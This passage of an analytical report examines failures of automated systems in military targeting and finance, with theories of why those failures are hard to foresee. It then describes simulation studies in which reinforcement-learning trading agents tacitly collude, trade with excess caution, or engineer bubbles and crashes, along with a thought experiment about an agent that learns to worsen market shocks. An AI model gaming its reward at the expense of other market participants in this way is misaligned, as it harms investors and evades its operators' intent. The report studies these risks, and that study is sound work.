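The death counts are uncertain too. Airwars, in *US Forces in Somalia*, estimates that declared or likely American actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007. The lower figure is smaller than the 104 deaths in the table, which covers only four years, so the table presumably includes weaker reports than the lower estimate does. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019, and a change of collector can alter a count even if the actual number of deaths stays the same.

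Shabibi's more cautious claim, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, still holds. The same data provide only weak evidence that Maven increased it.

### What financial firms report about their AI

Surveys measure how widely financial firms use AI and how much they let it decide. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), produced with the FCA, is the third in a series that began in 2019. According to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, 75% of the 118 participating firms were using AI. The share in 2022 was 58%. The two authorities were working on an updated survey in 2026, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, but the 2024 results are still the latest they have published.

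Firms said 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making. Only 2% of uses were fully autonomous, and most of the models had a small impact on the business or its customers, according to The Stack. These figures are only partly reassuring because the survey counted uses, not decisions. A bank might have 49 tools that summarise documents and one that places a million orders a day on its own. That one tool would make up 2% of the bank's uses but take nearly all of the actions that could go wrong.

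Nearly half of the firms using AI told the authorities that they only partly understood it. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named. This is some evidence of monoculture, though two banks that buy the same model may use it for different jobs.

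AI agents have spread since then. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) describes an industry moving from older machine learning towards "increasingly autonomous agentic AI systems". In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Together, these figures mean that about 58% of all the firms had autonomous agents.

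This 58% is not directly comparable with the British 2%, because the first is a share of firms and the second a share of uses. The surveys also drew on different samples, and "autonomy" can mean anything from answering a routine email to moving money. Agents have probably become much more common since 2024, but these figures cannot show how much more independent they are.

The figures also cover the whole financial sector, so they give little information about how traders use agents. The best evidence on trading desks is still Hall's remark about cautious firms, which predates most of the recent growth in agents.

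None of these surveys gives a failure rate. The law firm Burges Salmon quotes a warning from another recent global survey that "errors become harder to detect" when decisions become more automated. If that is right, a firm with more automation could in good faith report fewer errors because it detects fewer of them.

### Incident registers

Registers record individual accidents, usually from news reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by volunteers and researchers, includes the British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003. Its entry, *Incident 444*, attributes the launch to the US Air Force, but Army units operated the Patriots, and one of the three articles attached to the entry refers only to "American troops". The entry also lists the US Air Force among the victims, although both of the dead were British.

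The mistake matters to anyone using the database to compare services or look for patterns. A researcher counting accidents by operator would attribute this one to the wrong service and might then look for its causes in the wrong training manuals.

The classification is also weak. Software put the entry in a category for AI that lacks "capability or robustness" and listed AI as the main cause. Several causes that military reviewers identified, such as poor training, do not fit that category. The database also stores conflicting accounts without resolving them. According to a 2004 article, the crew had 60 seconds to decide, but according to later accounts they had less than ten.

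The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and label news reports of AI incidents. This makes it fast and broad, but nobody has investigated most of the events before they are counted. Its totals therefore depend on press coverage as well as on the number of accidents. An automatic system could record an AI incident from the early articles that blamed AI for the jets lost over Kuwait, even without any evidence that AI was involved.

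Incident registers are still useful for finding examples of a certain kind of failure, though their totals are not very reliable. A reader can start with a register and then look for an official inquiry into the case.

### Secrecy and near misses

Military secrecy affects every count of civilian harm. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents from US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia. The command had tracked seven reports of American or allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. It publicly acknowledged no civilian casualties for that year and only two for more than a decade of strikes and raids.

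Some of those reports may have been false, and al-Shabaab, the armed group the Americans were fighting, had reasons to exaggerate. Outsiders now have even less information to check them against, because Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026) in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*. Extending the Somalia comparison to 2026 would add a record number of strikes, with almost no official information about their victims.

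Official admissions can also come late. In August 2026, the Pentagon accepted in a report that two American strikes in Yemen the previous year had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). The report was leaked to the press before it appeared online. Nothing links the strikes to an AI error, but a tally of official admissions compiled at the end of 2025 would have omitted all of these deaths.

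Even when the military admits a death, it may not record whether AI was involved. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, died in one of the February 2024 strikes that an American official had publicly linked to Maven. Asked about his case, a military spokesperson first said there was no sign that AI had been used, and then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's reviews of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The military could therefore investigate an AI error and record it as an ordinary mistake.

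Financial firms have their own reasons not to disclose failures. A firm that loses money through a bad program will not want to alarm clients or help rivals, and outsiders may not notice a small loss. The SEC's order gives details of Knight Capital's smaller accident in 2011 only because the disaster a year later led to an investigation.

Under-reporting makes both totals and trends unreliable. Suppose targeting software contributes to ten accidents a year and two become public. If journalists pay more attention and uncover four, the published count doubles although the software is no worse. The count can also fall without any drop in accidents when a government stops publishing. Since press interest in military AI rose sharply in 2026, a rise in reported incidents that year would be hard to interpret.

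Near misses are the hardest events to count because they leave no victims and give outsiders little reason to ask questions. They are probably more common than accidents, so they could reveal a weakness sooner. The public probably knows about the Gettysburg's near miss with a second jet only because the cruiser's other missile hit the first.

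## Theories of why these failures are hard to foresee

Trading firms and armed forces test their systems before relying on them, yet they did not foresee most of the failures covered in the official investigations. Researchers have proposed several reasons, and each explains some cases better than others.

### Accidents that come from the system

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* starts from the fact that nothing people build or run is perfect, so engineers add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way nobody anticipated and defeat all the safeguards.

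Perrow calls some accidents normal because they follow from how a system is built, even though they are rare. Complex interactions and tight coupling make these accidents more likely. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and no time to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone else can teach the class if a lecturer is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failure does damage at once but is easy to understand. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so damage may spread before anyone works out what is happening.

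At Three Mile Island, four things went wrong, and three of them had happened before. Operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

The Patriot shooting of the F/A-18 in 2003 fits this description. A false track, launchers on standby and a misunderstood order combined to destroy the jet, and none of them would have done so alone. Putting the launchers on standby was a precaution, but it gave a routine order the effect of an order to fire. Scott Sagan, who studied accidents and near misses in America's nuclear forces, similarly argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good.

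The Flash Crash also fits Perrow's account of system accidents, since thousands of programs affected one another within seconds and nobody could see them all. Knight Capital's failure, which came from one server with the wrong code on it, is a weaker example. Perrow distinguishes system accidents from the far more common failures of a single component, which people could have prevented. He counts the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters as avoidable, and Knight Capital's failure probably belongs with them.

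Perrow's theory also helps explain why Knight's staff struggled to respond. Tightly coupled systems need fast decisions from the top, but when they are also complex, people close to the problem need to work out what has gone wrong. Someone needed to disconnect Knight's router at once, but only the technicians could find the fault, and they left the router trading while they looked for it.

Perrow's theory is hard to test. He plots many kinds of system on a chart of complexity and coupling, but neither axis has units, and after an accident it is easy to find complexity that seemed harmless before. The theory gives good reasons to expect surprises in electronic markets and air defence, but it cannot predict how many.

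### Organisations that seldom fail

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They studied the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts describes what these "high reliability organisations" had in common. In an emergency, the person who knew most made the decision, whatever their rank. Training was continuous, crew members checked one another's work, and urgent information travelled by several routes. Carriers, for example, had 20 different communication devices.

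The Patriot crews of 2003 had few of these habits. But Roberts, one of the field's founders, accepts that researchers have never agreed on what counts as a high reliability organisation. In most studies, researchers also start with organisations they already think are reliable. They cannot show that good habits cause safety without also studying organisations that have the same habits and more accidents. Sagan compared both theories with the record of America's nuclear forces and found the Berkeley account inadequate.

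Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both sides. They argue that the Berkeley group did not study tightly coupled systems. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. The group observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain can delay flights in bad weather. War leaves much less of that slack, and the paper cites the Vincennes as evidence that combat makes reliable crews less reliable. The Gettysburg, which was escorting a carrier under attack, is a newer example.

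They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. Backups do make a system more complex, but engineers can make it simpler by removing a hazard, as Knight could have done by deleting Power Peg in 2003, or by separating parts that do not need to be connected.

*Machine Failing* (2024) finds both theories too narrow for military software and points to flaws in how armed forces buy and develop it. This correction is useful because even an excellent crew can do little about a bad classification rule that engineers wrote years earlier.

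### A program that reacts to its own trades

The fund's program in the Flash Crash aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume, and its own sales were part of that volume. A toy model shows the danger. Let s(t) be the number of contracts the program sells in minute t, and let V be the volume from unrelated trading. Let k be the number of times short-term traders resell each contract they get from the program. Every contract it sells then adds one trade, plus k more as traders pass the contract on:

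s(t) = 0.09 × (V + (1 + k) × s(t−1))

Suppose V is 10,000 contracts a minute and k is 2. Starting from nothing, the program sells 900 contracts in the first minute, 1,143 in the second and 1,209 in the third, and then settles near 1,230 a minute. If k is 12, it sells 900, then 1,953, then 3,185, and sales keep rising. It would sell 75,000 contracts within ten minutes, compared with about an hour when k is 2.

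The outcome depends on 0.09 × (1 + k), the number of extra contracts the program sells for each one it sold a minute earlier. If this factor is below 1, each round of extra selling is smaller than the one before, and sales settle at 0.09V ÷ (1 − factor). If it is 1 or more, sales keep growing.

| Resales per contract (k) | Factor | Contracts sold per minute, once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 989 |
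| 2 | 0.27 | 1,233 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 1,957 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 4,737 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 90,000 |
| 12 | 1.17 | Grows without limit |

Experience on calm days would give little warning of this. A trader who had seen k vary between 2 and 5 might draw a straight line through those results and expect about 3,650 contracts a minute at k = 12.

The model is an illustration, not a reconstruction of 6 May 2010. It leaves out prices, holds everyone else's trading constant and lets traders resell forever. In the actual event, the fund had a fixed amount to sell, and other traders pulled out.

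Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, derives a similar threshold for AI agents that manage money for ordinary investors. Many of these agents would follow automatic rules that sell shares when prices fall. If a sale moves the price in proportion to its size, an initial fall of Δp grows to

Δp ÷ (1 − κ),

where κ is the further fall that automatic selling causes for each 1% fall. When κ is 0.5 the fall doubles, at 0.8 it is five times as large, and at 0.95 it is twenty times as large. The value of κ rises with the share of the market that agents manage, the fraction of them that follow such a rule, how much they sell in response, and how far each sale moves the price. There is therefore a critical share of the market above which the formula sets no limit to the fall.

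Kohli does not expect real markets to reach that point. Price impact usually grows more slowly than order size, roughly with its square root, so the loop weakens as selling builds up. Another of Kohli's proofs implies that selling more slowly should help against rules triggered by volatility but not against rules triggered by losses. In Kohli's fuller simulation, however, slower selling worked better against the rules triggered by losses, which is a reason for caution about simple models of this kind, including the one above.

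*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models cascades among AI agents as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The cascade dies out if each event triggers fewer than one further event on average, the same condition as in the toy model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all react to a shock at once, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). Using more models may not solve this problem, for a simple statistical reason.

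Suppose a bank averages the forecasts of N models. Each model's error has variance σ² (a measure of how widely the error is spread), and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N].

The second term shrinks as the bank adds models, but the first does not. If ρ is 0.3, ten models reduce the variance to 0.37σ² and 100 models to 0.307σ², but it can never fall below 0.3σ². Most of the reduction comes from the first few models. With independent errors, 100 models would reduce the variance to 0.01σ². The same holds for a market in which thousands of investors each follow one of the models.

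Ross, So and colleagues measured this correlation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). They gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied in recent price trends, analysts' opinions and the gap between a share's price and its true value. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained and compared what was left. However many models they averaged, the variance of this remainder did not fall below 0.010, about half the 0.021 for a single model. More capable models agreed more with one another, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. A bank that buys models from three suppliers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

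The evidence is still thin. It comes from 21 pairs of seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Models can also share accurate information, and Ross and colleagues found that agreement among models helped to keep prices near their true value in that case.

Kohli turns the formula into an "effective number" of independent decision-makers. It depends on three quantities: the correlation c between different companies' models, the concentration H of the market (the sum of the squared market shares), and the share h of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. For a very large number of clients it is

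1 ÷ [(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c) × H)].

One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli takes the value of c, 0.48, from Ross and colleagues and sets h at 0.4. With these values, millions of clients would behave like about two independent investors. Splitting the market equally among a very large number of providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

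The figure of two depends heavily on h, which is assumed rather than measured. If clients' circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, the effective number would be about six. Kohli also proves that a regulator could estimate the effective number from totals, without seeing any client's trades. The total for a million agents swings widely if they act together, because their purchases and sales don't cancel out as they mostly would if the agents acted independently.

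Agents that rate shares similarly do not necessarily cause a crash. An agent that rates one share poorly usually sells it to buy another, so the money stays in the market. In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling came from agents following similar automatic selling rules, and did not increase when more of them used the same model. If that is right, Breeden's worry applies more to the risk rules that firms attach to their agents than to the models inside them.

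### New conditions and incomplete goals

A system can do well in tests because the tests rarely include the conditions in which it fails. Suppose a classifier is wrong 0.5% of the time in ordinary conditions and 50% of the time under heavy radar interference. If interference affects 1% of the test cases, the overall error rate is about 1%. If it affects 40% of cases in a war, the same classifier is wrong about 20% of the time, which nobody could predict from the overall test score.

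Hall, the Bank of England committee member, gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders. It nearly collapsed in 1998 after financial crises in Asia and Russia, and the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. LTCM's risk calculations did not go back far enough to include volatile periods such as 1987. Hall expects that neural networks could repeat the pattern. Several calm, profitable years draw money into a strategy, and as it gets crowded, firms borrow more to keep up their returns. They are then most exposed when conditions change, so a long record of success can be a poor sign of safety.

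Letting a network keep learning is only a partial remedy, because the network can adjust too strongly to recent events and overwrite what it learned earlier. Researchers call this overwriting "catastrophic forgetting".

The Patriot missile system operated in a new environment and had an unsuitable goal. Hawley writes that the designers included automatic mode partly because it was already available from Safeguard. That older system was meant to defend against the opening salvo of a nuclear war, when almost any false alarm was better than a miss.

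The right threshold for firing depends on the relative harm of the two possible errors. Let p be the chance that a target is hostile, M the harm from missing a hostile target and F the harm from hitting a friendly one. Firing does less harm on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. If missing a hostile target is 1,000 times worse than hitting a friendly one, the battery should fire whenever p is above about 0.1%, but if the two are equally bad, it should wait until p is above 50%. These invented values illustrate how a rule that is sensible in one war can be reckless in another where the relative harms differ.

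With reinforcement learning, the missing part of a goal may be harder to spot. Hall describes a thought experiment in which a trading agent is rewarded for profit and learns to predict what other traders will do. If unstable markets bring the biggest profits, the agent could learn to make shocks worse. This behaviour would appear only during a shock, so nobody would notice it on a normal day. Training on people's feedback might help, but it leaves the firm with a goal that no one has written down. No public investigation has found an agent that behaved this way.

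### Opponents who adapt and rivals who hide

Most tests use past data, so they cannot show how people will react to the system being tested. Navinder Sarao, for example, placed fake orders designed to mislead programs that read the order book. A program could have done well on years of earlier records and still have been misled by his orders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised armed forces to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy could influence the system's inputs, until researchers understood such attacks better. This advice would rule out most battlefield uses, and armed forces have not followed it.

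Secrecy causes a separate problem, because each side can test its system only against a guess about the other's. Suppose country A's system answers every attack with one 1.2 times as strong, and country B's answers with one 0.9 times as strong. B's designers can truthfully tell their leaders that their system always responds with less force than it faced. But each round, in which both sides respond once, multiplies the violence by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so it doubles in nine rounds. B cannot work this out without knowing A's figure. Diplomats have about two months to act before the violence doubles if each round takes a week, but nine seconds if each takes a second.

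Defense One (2015) used the Flash Crash, in which trading programs drove prices down, as an example of what can happen when automated systems interact at high speed. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examined the danger of accidents with autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, told 80,000 Hours that competition pushes each side to react faster, even if faster decisions are worse, because a slower side may not keep up. He worries that this could lead to a "flash war", in which military systems escalate a conflict before leaders can stop them.

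Regulators contain flash crashes with circuit breakers, which battlefields lack (Foreign Policy, 2018). An exchange can stop buyers and sellers together because all of them trade through it. Enemies have no shared system that could stop them both, and neither will want to stop first unless it knows the other will follow.

The comparison has limits. Missiles take time to arrive and eventually run out, whereas a trading program can send orders all day at almost no cost. No single price links every weapon in a war, so one side's action does not automatically affect all the others. In the air-defence failures described earlier, one side made a mistake and no automated system retaliated. Flash war is therefore a prediction from an analogy, and no known conflict has tested it. It is probably most plausible for cyber attacks, which can take effect almost immediately.

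The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania extends the comparison to decision-support systems. The comparison is less convincing there because a person still has to approve each action, which slows the exchange. It would be more convincing if officers approved recommendations within seconds.

### Warnings that people ignored

All these theories may make the failures seem harder to foresee than they were. In several cases someone had anticipated the problem, and in others a routine check would have found it.

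Hawley's 1992 paper on Patriot is the clearest example. He summarised existing research on people and automation, applied it to air defence, and argued for caution with automatic mode. He failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. After the 2003 shootings he gave the paper, by then 12 years old, to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. One of the inquiry's technical specialists told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in that war. In the years between, the Army had put less experienced people in Patriot crews and trained them less.

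| Failure | What people knew or could have checked | What was very hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Dhahran, 1991 | Israeli data showed how fast the error grew | When a Scud would come |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Tests had shown that the computer mislabelled tracks | That interference, launchers on standby and a misunderstood order would coincide |
| Flash Crash, 2010 | The program ignored price, and the same company had once sold more carefully | How few buyers would be left at 2:45 |
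| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code was still on the servers, and nobody compared them | Very little |
| Minab, 2026 | An analyst had recorded the change to the building in 2019 | Very little |

In most cases, people overlooked a weakness they could have found, but they could not have known the timing or the exact chain of events. The Flash Crash was arguably the hardest to foresee, because its severity depended on what thousands of traders would do, which each of them kept private.

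Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Perrow points out that investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, but nobody inspects the plants that had both conditions but no accident. Other brokers in 2012 may well have had old code on their servers too. Nobody has counted the warnings from 1992 that were not followed by a failure.

But some precautions, such as comparing the code on Knight's eight servers or restarting a Patriot, take so little money or time that they are worth taking even if the warning is nearly always false. If the code comparison had cost $100, it would have paid for itself by preventing one $460 million loss in 4.6 million software releases.

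Sagan argues that organisations neglect such checks because groups within them have other priorities. He found that America's nuclear forces often failed to learn from accidents because production pressure, group interests and "macho" values came before safety. The 2008 financial crisis led to a similar dispute. *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown* (2010) blamed the complexity and tight coupling of the mortgage business. In *The meltdown was not an accident* (2010), Perrow rejected this use of his own theory. He argued that there had been many warnings and that leading financiers knew the risks they were taking, while complexity mainly made deception easier and spread the damage further.

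Organisations can also limit the harm from a failure without foreseeing its cause. Dulac and colleagues observe that shipbuilders do not need to predict every way a ship might sink before they install lifeboats. Similarly, Knight could have limited its losses without knowing about Power Peg, because a control that disconnected the router after it had lost a few million dollars would have worked whatever the fault was.

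## Simulation experiments with AI traders

No public investigation has found a trading agent that taught itself to profit at the market's expense. Researchers can look for such behaviour in simulations, where learning systems trade with one another millions of times. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that simulated trading programs can earn much of the extra profit that a cartel (a group of firms that agree not to compete) would make. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

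### A market with two learning traders

Each period in the simulated market has one new asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. Two speculators know exactly what the asset will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell. Noise traders buy or sell at random, for instance because they need cash. Inattentive investors ignore news about the asset and buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

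Each speculator is a reinforcement-learning program whose only reward is its own profit, (value − price) × quantity. When the asset is worth more than average, both programs should buy, but every unit that either one buys raises the price for both. Suppose the asset is worth g more than average, each unit bought raises the price by λ, and there are I speculators. If each places the most profitable order it can, given the others' orders, it buys g ÷ [(I + 1) × λ]. In a cartel, each would buy only g ÷ (2 × I × λ).

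The table shows this calculation for two speculators, with g at 1, no noise, and λ at 0.002, which is close to its value in the main simulations.

| | Units each buys | Rise in price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 0.67 | 56 |
| Cartel | 125 | 0.50 | 63 |
| One speculator breaks ranks | 188 and 125 | 0.63 | 70 and 47 |

A speculator in a cartel can gain at its partner's expense by secretly buying more, so human cartels usually need an agreement and a way to enforce it. Dou and colleagues score the programs' profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (a perfect cartel).

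The programs use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of estimates of how much profit will follow from each order size in each situation. A situation consists of the last period's price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. With 3,100 possible situations and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

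new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

At first the programs choose order sizes at random, but over time they increasingly choose the size with the highest estimate. The researchers ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting and continued each until neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

### Punishing large price moves

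In a market with little noise and many inattentive investors, the programs' average score was about 0.75, and their profits were about 10% higher than under competition. Prices in this market depend almost entirely on the speculators' orders, so the programs can tell from the last price whether someone traded heavily. They learned what economists call a price-trigger strategy, placing small orders after a moderate price move and large ones after a big move. When both place large orders, both earn less, so the response works as a punishment for trading too much.

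The programs got there without reasoning about each other:

1. While both traded at random, large orders earned the most, so both programs came to prefer them.
2. Once both were placing large orders regularly, those orders earned much less, and the estimates for them fell in every situation.
3. Eventually small orders had the higher estimate after a moderate price move. Both programs switched to them in that situation, which kept the next price move moderate and so brought the same situation back.
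4. After a big price move, a large order was still the best choice, because the other program would place one too.

To check this explanation, the researchers disturbed the market after the programs had finished learning. A tiny random order had no effect. Larger orders made both programs trade heavily in the next period, and this response was about the same whatever the size of the order and faded after about two periods. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it gained at the other's expense, but then both traded heavily and lost. In the most convincing test, the researchers removed the last price from the programs' memory, and the extra profit fell to zero.

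### Learning to be too cautious

When there is a lot of noise, the last price is a poor guide to what the other speculator did, so the punishment strategy fails. The programs still earned more than they would have under competition, but for a different reason.

Suppose a large order earns 12 on average, but each one either makes 62 or loses 38, depending on what the noise traders do. A small order reliably earns 10. If a run of bad luck pushes the program's estimate for large orders below 10, the program switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the estimate stays too low. After a run of good luck, by contrast, the program keeps placing large orders, and the new results bring its estimate back towards 12.

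If both programs make this mistake, both trade less and the price moves less against them, which raises their profits. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more, it earned more and the other did not respond, but the first program still returned to small orders in the next period. The researchers call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the punishment strategy.

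The programs also became too cautious when there were few inattentive investors, whatever the level of noise. The market maker then focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it receives. The speculators have to trade lightly to avoid revealing what they know, so noise traders again account for most of the price movement.

| Inattentive investors | Noise | Source of extra profit | Profit per speculator | Who loses |
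|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Low | Punishment | About 54 | Inattentive investors, 108 |
| Many | High | Caution | About 54 | Inattentive investors, 88; noise traders, 20 |
| Many | Extreme | Caution | About 54.5 | Noise traders, about 125 |
| Few | Moderate | Caution | About 0.54 | Noise traders, 1.08 |

In the extreme case, the inattentive investors gained about 16. Collusion was strongest when noise was either very low or very high, and weaker in between. It generally decreased as the number of speculators rose. Giving future profits more weight in the programs strengthened the punishment strategy but had little effect on excess caution.

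Both kinds of collusion made the market less liquid and prices less accurate. As a rough estimate from the formulas above, two competing speculators move the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value. At a score of 0.75, they move it only about 58% of the way, so the remaining error is a quarter larger, although their profits rise by only about 10%. Other investors bear this as a steady cost. The model could hardly produce a crash, because every asset expires after one period.

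The programs followed their instructions to maximise profit, and the harm was an interaction effect because it came from how they affected each other. The punishment strategy is also a specification failure, at least from a regulator's point of view, because the reward did not rule out profits from weaker competition.

### Would real trading programs do the same?

The simulations in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasted one second of the US trading day, that would be between three and 8,500 years. In a discussion of the paper, Yang asked whether firms train programs for that long and whether they have enough data to do it. Yang also pointed out that real market conditions change from one episode to the next, while the simulated market kept the same rules throughout.

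Dou and colleagues accept that training in a live market is impractical, but say that hedge funds often train trading programs in simulated markets first. This answers only part of the objection, because a firm that trains its program alone has to guess how its rivals' programs behave, whereas the two programs in the study learned by trading against each other. It is unclear whether programs trained separately would settle into the same pattern once they traded in the same market.

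A related problem is that both programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. In a draft from March 2025, Dou and colleagues wrote that this similarity helps collusion but is not necessary for it. They also argued that real firms may end up with similar systems because they build on similar foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In another simulation, the programs could choose how quickly to forget old results, which affects how accurately they learn. They could settle on less accurate settings, even though either program could have gained by switching to a more accurate one on its own. But at a real firm, engineers choose the algorithm, and they would probably upgrade it if they saw that doing so was profitable.

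The researchers chose Q-learning because it is easy to analyse and many newer methods build on it, though they acknowledge that trading firms may use something else. Giving the programs more memory made the punishment strategy more profitable, so a more capable system would not necessarily collude less. The researchers also argue that excess caution is a general feature of reinforcement learning, since a program that repeats successful actions gathers little evidence about those that failed. They leave tests with deep learning, which uses neural networks instead of Q-learning's table, to future work.

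Yang lists other simulations in which Q-learning programs preferred safe choices. In one, market makers did not undercut each other's prices. In another, by Yang himself, currency speculators launched fewer attacks and so avoided setting off crises. These results make the finding about caution more credible for Q-learning, but not for other methods. The currency simulation also shows that this bias can make a market more stable.

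In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial commentator Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it normally means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results: traders earn more than under competition, although each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. They concede that excess caution might not count under a stricter definition. Other investors lose the same amount whichever word is used, but Brown's point about the language is a good one and matters in law, because competition authorities look for communication or shared intent.

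Having two causes also makes regulation harder. Limiting a program's memory might prevent punishment strategies, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could make excess caution worse.

### Traders that plan ahead

Newer work by the same group gives the programs a planning module, which lets them consider how today's trades will affect tomorrow's prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market that also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy because prices have risen and sell because they have fallen, and arbitrageurs, who can't fully correct prices because their trading is limited.

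Suppose a share is worth $100 and two speculators buy until its price reaches $104. Trend-chasers notice the rise and push the price to $115. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back to $100. The speculators can also do the reverse, driving the price down and buying back cheaply.

This is harder to coordinate than trading cautiously. Once the price is at $115, each speculator wants to sell before the other does, so a plan to wait may fail just when it becomes valuable. And if one speculator doesn't join the early buying, no large bubble forms, which leaves the other with little means of punishing it. Dou reports that the programs overcame both problems without communicating, by using "compounded price-trigger rules". When trend-chasing was strong, they learned to create bubbles and then profit from the collapse. In a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, Goldstein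 (2026) described the result as crash-like reversals and more volatile prices.

This resembles the thought experiment by Hall, the Bank of England committee member, in which a profit-seeking agent learns to make shocks worse. It is a more serious danger than slightly inaccurate prices, and it would be hard to prosecute. The case against Navinder Sarao relied on evidence that he meant to cancel his orders, whereas the owner of a planning program might have intended only to make money. The finding depends on the amount of trend-chasing and on how well arbitrageurs can resist it. In a market with plenty of well-funded arbitrageurs, an attempt to start a bubble might lose money.

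### AI agents that manage savings

Kohli, whose formula for the number of independent decision-makers appeared earlier, also simulated a market in which AI agents manage money for ordinary clients. Each agent analyses the market, adjusts its client's portfolio, checks the risk every day and places trades. The agents trade 20 large American shares, whose returns come from reshuffled blocks of real data from 1990 to 2022. Half the agents sell when the market becomes volatile, and 30% halve a client's holdings after the client has lost 15%. Clients also consult their agents more often after a big market move.

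These rules resemble portfolio insurance, which covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in October 1987 and triggered automatic sales as the market crashed. Kohli's main measure is the size of the market-wide fall that the agents themselves cause over five days, in a case so severe that only 1% of five-day periods are worse.

This measure rose from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. It grew roughly with the square root of the agents' market share, as expected from the model's assumption about how trades move prices. The agents also caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those from a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client only every 21 trading days. That ratio is uncertain, and Kohli puts it at 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, at a 5% market share.

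Yearly volatility, an ordinary measure of risk, rose only from 19.5% to 19.7% even when the agents managed 15% of the market. The danger was concentrated in fast crashes. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, they deepened a fall of 39.7% by 8.6 percentage points. In the slower decline of 2008, the lowest point was 1.5 points higher with the agents, because they had sold early and begun to buy again before the market reached the bottom.

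Concentration among model providers did not make these market-wide falls larger, for the reason given earlier, but it did make the market fall further when one provider's model went wrong. Kohli fed false bad news to the agents of a single provider for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%.

Kohli then compared possible remedies, using the same clients and market conditions each time.

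| Remedy | Change in severe falls |
|---|---|
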